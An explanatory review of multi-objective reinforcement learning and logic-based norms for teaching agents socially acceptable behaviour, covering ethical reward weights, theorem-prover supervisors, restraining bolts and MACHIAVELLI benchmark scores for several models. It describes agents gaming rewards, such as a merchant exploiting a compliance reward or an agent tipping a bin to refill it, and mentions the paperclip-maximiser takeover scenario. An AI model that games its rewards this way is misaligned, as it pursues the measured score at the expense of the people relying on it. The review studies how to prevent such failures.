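# Learning socially acceptable behaviour with multi-objective reinforcement learning and causal models of responsibility

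## Agents with several goals and the norms they should learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program or robot that acts) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) gives the agent a separate reward for each objective at each step, so its task and the rules of acceptable conduct are scored separately instead of being combined into a single total. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave acceptably, use MORL to train agents that respect norms, which are social, legal or ethical rules that oblige, forbid or permit conduct in given circumstances. Causal models of responsibility are mathematical accounts of which agent caused an outcome and how much blame that agent deserves. A designer might combine these models with MORL so that an agent learns from a measure of its own blame as well as from its successes.

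A delivery robot in a town receives reward points from its operator for every parcel it delivers. It should also help people in need, for instance by calling for assistance when someone has fallen on the pavement, and it must not break things. These aims do not conflict on most streets, but they do when the robot is late, a cyclist lies on the ground, and the only short cut runs through a market stall's crockery. The robot has an obligation to help the cyclist, which takes time, and is prohibited from breaking the crockery. The reward for deliveries reflects neither norm.

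### Reward as a vector

At each time step the robot is in a state (where it stands, what it carries, who is nearby) and takes an action, such as driving on or stopping. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. After each action the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of such a problem, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards the robot collects, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

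A multi-objective Markov decision process differs from this model only in that its reward is a vector. The robot might receive (1, 0, 0) for a parcel, (0, 1, 0) for helping someone and (0, 0, −1) for breaking something. Its return is then also a vector, as is the value of a policy, which is the policy's average return. Vectors, unlike single numbers, cannot always be ranked from smaller to larger, and in general no policy is best on every objective.

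Scalarisation turns the vector back into one number, most often by a weighted sum. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car whose passenger has a bad back and is in no hurry, and so gives a weight of 0.1 to speed, 0.5 to cost saving and 0.4 to comfort. As the car nears a speed bump, braking yields (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1) and accelerating yields (5, −0.2, −1). The weighted sums are 1 and 0, so the car should brake. A passenger who was late for a train might have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The sums would then be 0.34 for braking and 2.24 for accelerating, and the car would speed up. Once the weights are fixed, any standard single-objective algorithm can use the sum as its reward.

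### Compromises that no weights select

The weights are often unknown in advance or vary between users, so the agent needs a set of policies to choose from. One policy dominates another when it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy dominates it.

There may be far too many Pareto-optimal policies to compute. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines the solution by the utility functions users could have, where a utility function is any rule that scores return vectors. A coverage set contains at least one best policy for each of these functions. If every user scores by a weighted sum, it is enough to find a convex coverage set, which consists of the Pareto-optimal policies that are best under some weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*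 (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) concludes that this smaller set is enough in many cases. Most algorithms for finding it train one neural network that takes the weights as an extra input. They vary the weights at random during training so that the network can produce a policy for any weights a user later supplies.

The set of policies that are optimal for some weighted sum can leave out the policy that a decent person would choose. Suppose the robot has three policies, all equally careful with crockery, and write their returns as (parcels, help). The first only delivers and earns (10, 0), the second only helps and earns (0, 10), and the third does some of each and earns (4, 4). Among these three, the compromise is Pareto-optimal, because each extreme policy scores zero on an objective where the compromise scores 4. If parcels have a weight of w and help has a weight of 1 − w, the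 policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so the better of the two extremes always scores at least 5, and no weighted sum selects the compromise. If the compromise had earned (6, 6), equal weights would have selected it.

The robot could get round this by tossing a coin each morning and following one of the extreme policies all day. On average that yields (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives, so the compromise is no longer Pareto-optimal once such mixtures count as policies. Whether the mixture is acceptable depends on whether the utility function is applied before or after averaging. If utility is the smaller of the two returns, as it might be for someone who wants neither aim neglected, scoring the average returns gives the mixture 5 and the compromise 4. Scoring each day and then averaging gives the mixture 0, because every day it neglects one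 aim entirely. The first criterion is called scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns. They agree under a weighted sum, which is one reason the difference is easy to overlook. The difference matters a good deal for norms, because a person left on the pavement on Tuesday gains nothing from the robot's attentiveness on Wednesday.

Deschamps and colleagues make the same point with a lorry that serves two clients. If the lorry picks one client at random in each episode, it is fair on average, but the client left without a delivery may end the contract. They propose a policy that takes past deliveries into account and alternates between the clients within the episode. A policy that always takes the same action in the same state cannot alternate in this way, so an agent that must satisfy a norm on each occasion may need to remember its past actions.

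Lexicographic ordering ranks the objectives instead of weighting them, and a lower objective counts only among policies that are equally good on all higher ones. With "break nothing" at the top, no number of parcels makes up for a broken plate. Under a weighted sum, enough parcels would always outweigh the plate, although a designer who knows the maximum number of parcels per day can set the weight on damage high enough that this never happens in practice. With finitely many policies, large enough weights on the higher objectives reproduce any ranking. When returns vary continuously, this equivalence fails, and no single-number score can represent the order. Ranking also misses the compromise, since putting parcels above help gives (10, 0) and putting help above parcels gives (0, 10). A rule that first requires a return of at least 3 on help, and only then maximises parcels, would select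 the compromise.

### Where the teaching signal comes from

All of this takes the objectives as given, but somebody has to supply them. The agent can learn about a norm from environmental reward, demonstrations, pairwise preferences or corrections during use.

The agent learns from environmental reward about the consequences that a designer thought to measure. If the robot loses a point for each broken plate, it can discover which routes and speeds endanger plates. It cannot discover a norm that nobody put into the reward, and it may learn to breach one. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes software that trades home-generated electricity for a household. Bluff bids may well earn the software the highest reward even though they are unacceptable.

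Demonstrations can teach a robot norms that nobody has written down, such as slowing near a school as a human courier does. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour, can partly recover such norms. But the same behaviour can have several explanations: a courier who walks round a flower bed may want to protect the flowers or keep her shoes clean. People also act against their own preferences, as Deschamps and colleagues note from work in economics, and demonstrations cannot teach a norm if the situation it applies to never arises in them.

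Pairwise preferences, in which a person says which of two behaviours is better, are most useful for learning how people trade one norm off against another. Suppose a person scores behaviours by a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1. If they prefer (4, 4) to (10, 0), then 4 exceeds 10w, so w, the weight on parcels, must be below 0.4. If they also prefer (4, 4) to (0, 10), the weight on help must be below 0.4 too. No two such weights add up to 1, so these answers show that the person does not judge behaviour by a weighted sum. Some methods combine preferences with demonstrations, including MORAL, which learns reward functions from experts and uses people's preferences to balance them.

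Corrections made while the agent is at work can reveal a norm for a situation that no designer foresaw, or show that a norm has changed since training. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh animal safety against production. If possible, they want the system to hand the decision to a responsible person or shut down safely. Otherwise, they want it to act, report what it did and let people review it. However, a correction usually comes after a breach, when somebody has already suffered the consequences.

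### Whether one number is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) doubt that agents need a vector of rewards. *Reward is enough* proposes that perception, language, social skill and the other marks of intelligence can all arise because they help an agent collect more reward, meaning a single number at each step. A squirrel that only minimises hunger still needs perception to find good nuts, memory to find them again and social skill to keep them from being stolen. Even a reward of +1 for each round pebble might, in a world as complex as ours, lead an agent to study tides, use tools and set up a company to collect pebbles. Their main evidence from machines is AlphaZero, which learnt Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and picked up openings, tactics and endgames along the way. They argue that a single reward can also represent weighted combinations of objectives, attitudes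 to risk and feedback from people. They treat multi-objective learning as a specialised formulation whose solutions do not usually generalise.

Vamplew and colleagues answer that vector rewards are more general, because a single reward is a vector with one component. They point to the compromises that weighted sums miss and to lexicographic orderings. They also argue from biology that animals must respond to pain at once but can tolerate hunger for hours, and that an animal's brain values food and water differently as its needs change. They consider Go a poor guide because it has one clearly defined objective, unlike most tasks outside games.

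A single reward can capture some goals that are not weighted sums, so the argument from weighted sums proves less than it may seem to. Suppose a designer already knows that the robot should maximise the smaller of its parcel total and its help total. The designer can reward the robot at every moment by the amount that smaller total has risen. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole day. A robot that remembers its running totals and maximises this sum will choose the compromise over either extreme, and over the coin toss. The framework of Silver and colleagues allows this, because it lets an agent act on its entire history.

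The reply is stronger on cases where the designer does not know the utility function or later changes it. Vamplew and colleagues describe an autonomous car that has learnt from a single reward balancing travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If the price of fuel rises, someone must redesign the reward and the car must learn again. A car that had kept the four rewards separate and learnt policies for many weightings in advance could switch policies at once. They use this ability in a cycle for the responsible use of such systems, in which the agent computes a set of policies, an overseer selects one, and after a review of the results the overseer may select another or add an objective. This flexibility is directly relevant to norms, which differ between people and change over time.

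The two groups are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues ask what could give rise to intelligence, and they distinguish their claim from the older reward hypothesis, that a reward can express any goal. Vamplew and colleagues grant that a single reward may suffice for some abilities, such as imitation and the acquisition of knowledge, but their more serious objection is that it is an unsafe way to build a powerful agent. They liken the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes every resource, and enslaves humanity, to make paperclips. They concede that separate objectives would not guarantee control over such a machine either. Neither paper reports an experiment. For the more modest task of teaching a robot socially acceptable behaviour, the choice between one reward and several is mostly about who sets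 the trade-off, and whether anyone can inspect and change it afterwards.

### Why outcomes do not settle responsibility

Even when the objectives are kept apart, the robot has only totals of good and bad outcomes, which do not show who is responsible for them. If a vase breaks on the robot's round, its damage score falls by one whether the robot drove carelessly, a passer-by shoved it, or it met another robot in a doorway with room for one. A robot that drives carefully through the shop and one that races through and is lucky both score zero. Averaging over many runs removes some of the luck, but it does not divide a harm between two parties who regularly contribute to it. Dividing it requires asking what would have happened if the robot had braked, whether it could have foreseen the breakage, and what it would have given up by braking. Rewards record only what did happen, which is the reason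 for adding structural causal models. These consist of variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on others, so that one can compute the effect of a different action. Vamplew and colleagues come close to this idea when they ask that an agent explain what other trade-offs would have led to, but such an explanation covers the agent's own priorities and leaves out everyone else in the shop.

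### How machine ethics came to reinforcement learning

Machine ethics began largely without learning agents. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, date the field's rapid growth from a 2006 workshop of the AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. Much of the early work was "top-down", meaning that researchers took an ethical theory from philosophy and applied it to the decisions a machine faced. Work in reinforcement learning is mostly "bottom-up", with the agent learning acceptable behaviour from data. The reviewers searched for papers published before January 2024 and kept a few dozen of the 605 results (they report 62 in one place and 48 in another). The number of publications rose steadily from 2020 to a peak in 2023.

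These studies most often build ethics into the reward function. By the reviewers' classification, 22 papers modify the reward function and only eight modify the policy. Thirteen use multi-objective methods, fourteen use ordinary reinforcement learning, and seven use inverse reinforcement learning or a variant of it, with some overlap. Few of the papers name a moral theory, and most do not say whose idea of right and wrong the agent should learn. The reviewers call the danger "anecdotal ethics", meaning that methods develop around the moral sensibilities of the people who build them.

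The experiments are small and hard to compare. Many take place in grid worlds, simple maps of squares, where agents share food or keep out of forbidden areas. Two papers train an agent to play a vegan Pac-Man that should not eat the ghosts. Several experiments come from one team, whose agents must carry rubbish to a bin instead of throwing it at one another. Research groups seldom use each other's test settings, and they generally compare an ethical agent with one that has no ethics. Such comparisons show that adding a norm to the reward changes behaviour, but not which way of adding it is better.

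Deschamps and colleagues consider only multi-objective methods, which they say should serve the user, adapt as society changes, follow norms and take account of other agents. None of the 13 methods they rate meets more than two of these four requirements. Some gaps may be hard to close because the requirements can conflict, as when a passenger wants to go faster than the law allows. Vishwanath and colleagues regard it as established that multi-objective and constrained methods can produce ethical behaviour. They urge researchers to stop demonstrating this and to work on how objectives and constraints should represent the ethics.

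## Designing rewards so that the agent learns to act ethically

A designer who adds an ethical reward to the agent's task reward must decide how much weight to give it. If the weight is too small, the agent will accept the penalties and behave as before. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, knew of no earlier study that combined the two rewards in a weighted sum and could guarantee that the agent would learn to behave ethically. They and several co-authors have since worked out how to calculate a large enough weight.

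In this approach, the designer writes the weighted reward into the environment and leaves the agent's learning algorithm unchanged. Any agent that learns an optimal policy there should also act ethically. In his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, Rodríguez Soto (2023) contrasts this with the usual "agent-centric" practice of supplying an ethical reward and relying on the learning algorithm to produce ethical behaviour from it.

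### A moral value as norms and praise

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, define a moral value as a set of norms together with a function that scores actions from −1 (strongly demotes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it). Prohibited actions must have negative scores, while obligatory actions must score at least 0. The definition includes scores because norms alone cannot represent acts that are good but not required, such as charity, which philosophers call supererogatory.

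The ethical reward is the sum of a normative part and an evaluative part. The normative part is −1 for each norm the agent violates, either by doing something prohibited or by failing to do something obligatory that it could have done. The evaluative part is the action's score if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the agent is not penalised for conduct that is blameworthy but permitted. An ethical policy never incurs a normative penalty and earns the maximum possible evaluative reward. An ethical-optimal policy is the ethical policy with the highest return on the agent's own task, which amounts to a lexicographic ordering with ethics above the task.

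The definition is stricter than it looks, because an ethical policy must collect the maximum possible praise for good acts that are not obligatory. A delivery robot that breaks no norm and helps everyone it passes would still fail if it could find more people to help by patrolling the streets all day. An ethical-optimal robot would deliver a parcel only when it would not miss a chance to help by doing so. The group acknowledges in a footnote that the definition may seem too restrictive, but defends it as necessary for proving a guarantee. A designer can make it less strict by scoring fewer acts as praiseworthy.

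### Calculating the ethical weight

Suppose the task reward has weight 1 and the ethical reward has weight w. Policy A takes the robot through the market stall, breaking a plate, and returns 10 on the task objective and −1 on the ethical objective. Policy B goes round the stall and returns 8 and 0. The weighted sums are 10 − w for A and 8 for B, so B scores higher only when w exceeds 2. When w is 2, the policies tie and the agent could learn either.

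Policy C creeps through the stall and breaks a plate one day in ten, for a return of (9, −0.1). B beats C only if 8 is greater than 9 − 0.1w, so w must exceed 10. With a weight of 3, which is enough to rule out A, the robot would learn C. In general, for every unethical policy that earns more on the task than the ethical-optimal one, the weight must exceed the extra task return divided by the ethical return given up. The largest of these ratios usually comes from a policy that does a little harm, or risks harm occasionally, for a decent gain. A designer who knows only how many parcels the robot can deliver in a day cannot set the weight safely, because the weight needed also depends on how small a risk the robot can choose to run.

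A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these ratios is the largest, and any weight above it is sufficient. This is essentially the group's proof that a sufficient weight exists whenever at least one ethical policy does.

The algorithm starts from the convex coverage set, which the group calls the convex hull, so it does not have to examine every policy. It needs only the policies in this set that are optimal for a weight of 1 on the task reward and some positive weight w on the ethical reward. An existing method, Convex Hull Value Iteration, can find them by storing a set of return vectors for each state, where ordinary value iteration stores one number. The algorithm then selects the policies with the highest and second-highest ethical returns.

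Only the runner-up policy determines the weight, because further along the convex coverage set the agent gains less task return for each unit of ethical return it gives up. In the example, the runner-up is C, which gives the threshold of 10. The algorithm finds the smallest weight that puts the ethical-optimal policy ahead from every state, sets w slightly above it, and produces an ordinary environment whose single reward is the task reward plus w times the ethical reward.

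The group's test case is the Public Civility Game, a small grid in which two agents walk to their destinations and rubbish blocks the left-hand agent's path. That agent can throw the rubbish at the other agent, throw it aside, or take it to a bin, which takes longer. The other agent's behaviour is fixed. The left-hand agent receives a reward of 20 for arriving and −1 for every other step. In the 2021 version, the normative part of the reward is −10 for hitting the other agent, and the evaluative part is 10 for using the bin. The algorithm finds three policies.

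| Policy | Task return | Normative return | Evaluative return | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Obeys the norm but ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Uses the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight at 0.71. With this weight, an agent using Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state, learnt to use the bin. In the 2022 version, the ethical rewards are 1 and −1, and the threshold is 7. The weight is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, and the weight multiplied by the reward for using the bin comes to 7 in both versions.

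The figure of 7 can be worked out by hand. The published returns imply that using the bin delays arrival by one step. When the agent that ignores the bin arrives and earns 20, the agent that uses it earns −1 plus the weighted bonus, then earns its own 20 one step later, discounted to 20γ. Using the bin is therefore better if the weighted bonus exceeds 21 − 20γ, which is 7 with the group's discount factor of 0.7. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would need a bonus of more than 11, so it would ignore the bin in the environment built for the first agent. The promise about "any agent" therefore holds only for agents that discount the future as the designer assumed.

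### Several values in order of rank

People usually want an agent to respect more than one value. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence*, February 2026) extends the method to several values. An earlier workshop paper, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023), describes the construction and is the source of the figures below.

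A value system is a set of moral values ranked from most to least important. The agent's own goal is included in the ranking as the value of achievement, which may not come first. A policy is ethical if it is best under the lexicographic ordering of these values. The proof that suitable weights exist builds on the case of two objectives. It uses weights to combine the lower values into a single reward, then weighs the top value against that reward. Repeating this step extends the proof to any number of values, as long as the problem is finite.

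The group chooses the weights with a linear programme, a standard way of minimising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. For each rival policy in the convex coverage set and each possible starting state, the weighted return of the ethical policy must exceed the rival's by a small margin. All weights must be positive, and the weight on achievement stays at 1. The programme minimises the weighted return of the ethical policy because the group assumes that rewards cost the designer something.

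The example is an autonomous car on a grid, with safety ranked above comfort and comfort above achievement. The car moves up to two cells per step, while two pedestrians move partly at random. Arriving adds 14 to the achievement reward, and every other step subtracts 1. Hitting a pedestrian subtracts 10 from the safety reward, and driving over a bump subtracts 10 from the comfort reward. The relevant part of the convex coverage set contains 14 policies. The ethical policy returns 6 for achievement and 0 for the other two values, so the car hits nobody and avoids every bump. A car that pursued only achievement would get 10 for achievement, but −20 and −7.5 for the other two values. A Q-learning agent learnt the ethical policy. According to the 2026 article, the car's behaviour changes with the ranking of the values.

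If the 2023 paper lists the weights in the order in which it defines the rewards, they are 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. The weighted penalty is then smaller for colliding with a pedestrian (5.5) than for hitting a bump (7.5), which is odd because safety ranks above comfort. This does not contradict the theorem, since the weights only have to make the ethical policy optimal, and that policy incurs neither penalty. Other weights for safety and comfort would not improve the result of the linear programme either, because both returns are 0 and the quantity it minimises is 6 whatever their weights are.

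Other things being equal, a car forced to choose between protecting a pedestrian and avoiding a bump would protect the pedestrian, even in a situation the designer had not modelled. The single-value algorithm checks its weight from every state, whereas the linear programme checks only from the starting states, so it does not guarantee the ranking for a car that has strayed into a state the ethical policy never reaches. A designer could add constraints that preserve the ranking in those states too, but this would probably require larger weights.

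Computing time is a more immediate obstacle. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured it on an artificial grid with one dimension for each value. With seven cells along each dimension, the algorithm took about 6 seconds for four values, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and 4.8 hours for seven. Each added value multiplied the number of states by seven, but the time grew faster, by factors of roughly 8, 14 and 25. Almost all the settings with more than seven values exceeded a ten-hour limit.

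Computing the convex coverage set takes nearly all of this time. With seven values, choosing the ethical policy and solving the linear programme together took about a hundredth of a second. If people change how they rank their values, the designer can reuse the set and get new weights almost at once. Adding a new value requires computing the set again.

*A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020), the group's earliest paper in this line of work, studies games in which several agents learn at once. Agents that each pursue their own interest can settle into an unethical Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its policy alone. The method adds the penalties and the praise to every agent's reward. With these rewards, two Q-learning agents reached an ethical equilibrium in a civility game. The single-agent guarantee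 does not directly apply here, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. If the modified game still has several equilibria, the rewards alone do not determine which one the agents reach. More recently, *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, 2025) proposed using MORL to design protocols for organisations whose values conflict, and to train members to respect those values.

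### What the guarantee presupposes

The theorem holds for any ethical reward the designer specifies, including a bad one. Suppose the designer rewards the agent for each piece of rubbish it puts in the bin, and the agent can tip the bin over. The "ethical" policy is then to empty and refill the bin for as long as possible. Giving the ethical reward a sufficient weight makes this worse, because the agent will then neglect its task to do it.

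The group is wary of learning the ethical reward entirely from watching people, whose habits may not be ethical. The objection is fair, but avoiding this approach leaves the designer to write the norms and scores by hand.

The condition that an ethical policy exists is also strict, since a single policy must avoid every violation and collect the maximum praise. This demands more than the philosophers' phrase the group uses to sum it up, "ought implies can", suggests. If the robot must help a fallen cyclist and can reach him only through the crockery, it has no such policy. The group sets these dilemmas aside, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a true dilemma has good arguments for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would.

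When the condition fails, praise can outweigh violations, because the algorithm adds the two parts of the ethical reward. If breaking one plate lets the robot reach two people it would otherwise have missed, and each act of help scores 1, the total is 2 − 1 = 1, against 0 for keeping out of the stall. Many people would accept this trade-off, but it follows from the scale of the scores, not from anyone's decision about how much damage is acceptable to help someone.

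To compute the convex coverage set, the designer also needs to know the possible states and the probability of every transition between them, which is realistic for a grid but much less so for a street. The procedure is also somewhat circular, because the algorithm has already found the ethical policy by the time it finds the weight, and a designer who controls the agent could install that policy directly. The weighted reward seems most useful to someone who controls the incentives but not the agents, such as the operator of a platform that other people's software uses.

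Finally, the agent must reach the optimum, and the smallest sufficient weight leaves little room for error. In the Public Civility Game with a weight of 0.71, using the bin is worth 2.29 and ignoring it is worth 2.27, so a learner that falls 1% short of the optimum may never use the bin. Raising the weight would widen the gap and the theorem would still hold, though the weight would then be larger than the theorem requires.

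Q-learning with a complete table of states and actions is guaranteed to converge to the optimum if it tries every action in every state often enough. The neural networks needed for larger problems have no comparable guarantee. The guarantee also does not cover behaviour during training, when an agent learns the penalty for a violation largely by committing it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report a run in which the agent's returns took up to 1,500 episodes to settle, which is harmless in a simulation. The thesis also applies the method to a conversational agent that should collect as much survey information as possible while asking its questions respectfully. This agent learnt the intended behaviour too, but it was trained on a simulated user.

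### Measuring the trade-off in text games

MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, measures how much harm agents do in pursuit of reward but provides no guarantees about their conduct. It has 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenes, centred on social decisions. The agent reads a scene, chooses an action and scores points for achievements in the story. Its creators labelled the scenes with language models, which they found did this better than human annotators. They use the labels to calculate how much an agent seeks power, reduces other people's wellbeing (disutility) and commits ethical violations.

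A 2023 study by the creators of the Machiavelli Benchmark reported some tension between earning reward and behaving ethically. It also tried using language models to steer agents towards less harmful choices, and concluded that an agent can be both competent and moral. *Two flaws in the Machiavelli Benchmark*, written after its author set out to reproduce the work, praises the measures of harm but argues that two serious methodological flaws undermine the results.

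*Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* describes a new version of the benchmark for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. The new version scales every score so that an agent choosing at random gets 100. A higher game score is better, while lower is better on the three measures of harm. The results below, from June 2026, are for some newer models on 30 of the games.

| Model | Game score | Power | Disutility | Violations |
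|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 134.4 | 99.0 | 101.6 | 92.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.6 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 121.8 | 101.1 | 100.0 | 93.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about a third more points than random play, with slightly fewer violations and about as much harm on power and disutility. Claude Haiku 4.5 did less harm than Sonnet on both but scored fewer points than random play. Of any two of the three models, each does better on at least one of the four measures. The results give some support to a trade-off between points and harm, but violations do not fit this pattern, because Sonnet has the highest game score and the fewest violations.

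Three models are too few to establish a trend, and neither Claude model is the largest in its family. The set-up may also have lowered the scores. The models received no history of earlier scenes, which is a handicap in a long story, and only the two Claude models used a multiple-choice format.

A designer could in principle use MACHIAVELLI's labels as an ethical reward and look for a weight large enough to rule out every labelled harm. The labels would have to be very accurate, because such a large weight would also give the agent a strong incentive to exploit any scene that the language models had labelled wrongly.

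## Written norms as ranked objectives

Rules written for people are more complicated than a list of good and bad actions because they have conditions, exceptions and deadlines, and some apply only after somebody has broken another rule. Since 2021, Emery Neufeld and colleagues at TU Wien have worked on deriving an agent's penalties from norms stated in logic. The designer writes the rules, and a program works out when the agent has broken them.

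### Conditions, exceptions and broken rules

A conditional obligation, written O(α|β), requires α whenever β is true. For example, the delivery robot must call for help if a person has fallen, but the norm requires nothing if nobody has fallen. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something.

Exceptions usually take the form of permissions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a traffic rule that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. A human driver needs no further explanation, but a machine also needs the rule that turning right counts as proceeding, or it will not recognise the permission as an exception. It also needs a definition of safety, for instance that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

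A contrary-to-duty norm specifies what to do once a rule is broken. For example, the robot must not break crockery, but if it does break a plate, it must tell the stallholder. Suppose a designer combines the two into a single requirement, "break nothing, and report anything you break". Once the robot breaks a plate, it has failed the requirement whether or not it reports the damage, so it has no reason to report it.

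### A theorem prover as supervisor

The group's first system, the normative supervisor, is a separate program attached to the agent. At each step it translates the norms and the facts of the situation into defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation in which a stronger rule can override a conclusion. A theorem prover then derives which actions the norms forbid, and the supervisor removes them from the agent's options. If every option breaks some norm, the supervisor leaves the least bad ones.

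A supervised agent obeys the norms but does not plan around them. Neufeld imagines a car that reaches a private road, learns only there that it may not enter, and has to turn back. A car that had learnt the rule would have taken another route from the start. Neufeld therefore used the supervisor during training as well. Whenever the prover can show that the agent's action is forbidden, the agent receives a fixed penalty on a second, ethical objective.

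Neufeld proves that the size of this penalty does not affect which policies count as ethical, because doubling it doubles every policy's total and leaves their order unchanged. The proof applies only to the ethical objective. To combine that objective with the task, the agent still needs either a large enough weight, as calculated in the previous section, or a ranking of the two.

The test was a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, with one ghost on a five-by-three grid. Pac-Man wins by eating all the food pellets and earns extra points for eating the ghost while it is scared. Under the norms, Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person is not benevolent, and a blue ghost counts as a person.

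| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Task reward and penalties | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Task reward and penalties | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The agent trained with penalties still ate the ghost in about one game in seven. The supervisor prevented this, but an agent that had not learnt the norms played badly under supervision. Combining the penalty training with the supervisor gave the best results on everything, except for a rare accident in which Pac-Man collided with the ghost while eating the pellet that scares it.

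This system could not handle contrary-to-duty norms. Suppose the robot ought to go round the market stall but, if it does go through, ought to go slowly. The robot can do only one thing at a time, so the prover derives from the duty to go round that driving through is forbidden at either speed, and both speeds carry the same penalty. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) proposes counting each action's violations, which would make driving through fast worse than driving through slowly. It also introduces a precomputed filter that removes the need to run the prover at every step.

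### Penalties for violations over time

Checking whether the robot has kept a rule such as "deliver the parcel before dark" requires looking at more than one step. The group's next method borrows the restraining bolt, which De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019 and named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The designer writes each requirement in a temporal logic, which has operators such as "eventually" and "until". Software converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as events occur and reaches a final state when the formula is satisfied. Including the automaton's state in the agent's own state gives the agent the memory it needs to follow such rules, and ordinary learning algorithms still work.

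The original bolt rewards an agent for satisfying its formulas. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) shows how this can backfire with conditional norms. In the test game, a merchant gathers wood and ore, passes through areas where bandits attack, and sells the goods at a market. The norm forbids cutting wood. The merchant complies whenever it is not cutting wood, so it earns the reward at almost every step.

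In a small example with a discount factor of 0.9, no reward for compliance meets both of the necessary conditions. The reward must exceed 103 per step, or the merchant will do better by cutting the wood and selling it. It must also be below 60, or the merchant will do better by staying among the bandits, trying in vain to escape and collecting the reward until its injuries end the game.

Normative restraining bolts reverse the scheme by using each formula to describe a violation and penalising the agent when it occurs. In the same example, any penalty above 103 works because the merchant gains nothing by delaying.

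| Kind of norm | Example | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | When someone has fallen, call for help | Someone has fallen and the robot does not call |
| To maintain | After entering the hospital grounds, keep quiet until you leave | The robot makes a noise before it leaves |
| To achieve | After collecting a parcel, deliver it before dark | Darkness comes before delivery |

An exception cancels the penalty for a violation with an equal reward. If the norms permit the first load of wood, the agent receives a penalty of 100 and a reward of 100 for cutting it. The automaton also resets after each violation, so that the agent is penalised again for a second one. Without the reset, a merchant that had already gone through one dangerous area would have no reason to avoid the next.

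Separate penalties solve the contrary-to-duty problem. Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked there. They made the first dangerous area unavoidable. The merchant gave up its goods there, then took a route that avoided the second. But they had found these penalties by trial and error, which becomes unwieldy when norms conflict.

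### One objective for each norm

The ordered version replaces trial and error with a calculation. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), treat every norm as an objective of its own. At each step the reward vector has an entry of −1 for each norm the agent violates, 0 for each norm it does not, and a last entry for the task. If the penalties are r₁ to r_N, and vᵢ is 1 when the agent violates norm i and 0 otherwise, the weighted sum is

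task reward − r₁v₁ − r₂v₂ − … − r_N v_N.

This is the same reward as before, but the penalties have become weights, and methods for choosing weights now apply to them.

The designer supplies only a ranking of the norms. The target is a "prioritised compliance policy", the best policy under a lexicographic ordering of the norms' violation counts. The penalties come from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' procedure for value systems, which combines the convex coverage set with a linear programme.

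This version of the programme minimises the total penalty, r₁ + … + r_N, and requires the target to beat its rivals from every state, even those it would never reach. The merchant game has a single starting square, and the group's software checks only that square, so it loses the extra protection of checking the others.

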